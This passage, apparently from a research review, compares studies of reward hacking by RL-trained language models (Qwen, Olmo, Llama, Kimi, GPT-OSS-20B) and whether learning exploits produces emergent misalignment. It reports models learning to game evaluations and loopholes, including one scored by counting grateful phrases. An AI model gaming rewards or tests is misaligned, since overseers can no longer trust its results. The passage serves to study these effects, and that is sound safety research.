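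Training with a hint can also make exploitation depend on that hint. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a sentence that pointed to the loophole, and the models almost stopped exploiting it when the sentence was removed. If misalignment depends on the hint in the same way, tests without the hint would miss some of it.

The two groups disagree about the effect of many different exploits. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models just memorised three tricks, and that a wider variety would force a model to learn a general drive for reward, which would be more likely to affect its other behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a few tricks that always work encourage a model to see itself as a reward hacker, while many different ones teach it only a collection of techniques.

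So far the results fit the second view better. The models with the most varied exploits showed the least misalignment, and Llama 3.3 70B became misaligned with only two kinds of exploit available. But the models and the seeding differed along with the variety of exploits, so variety may not explain the difference in misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov also doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

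Yudelson and Ivanov also considered whether their models are unable to become misaligned. They think this is unlikely, because both models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Reinforcement learning may work differently, since the model learns from its own outputs instead of someone else's.

Golechha and colleagues also suggest that larger models might show more misalignment, and that open models might have too weak a sense of self to conclude that they are bad after doing something bad. The first suggestion fits the hinted Olmo runs but not Kimi K2.5, which is far larger than any Olmo model and showed no increase in misalignment.

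The second predicts that character training before reinforcement learning should make emergent misalignment more likely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* comes close to testing this. Its character-trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B had a rule never to game an evaluation. They learned to exploit anyway, but egregious misalignment stayed near zero.

The rules did limit how far the exploiting spread. On short written tasks unlike the coding environments, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models exploited about half as often as GPT-OSS-20B after the same reinforcement learning. What a model learns about itself before reinforcement learning may affect where it exploits, even when it doesn't prevent the model from learning to exploit.
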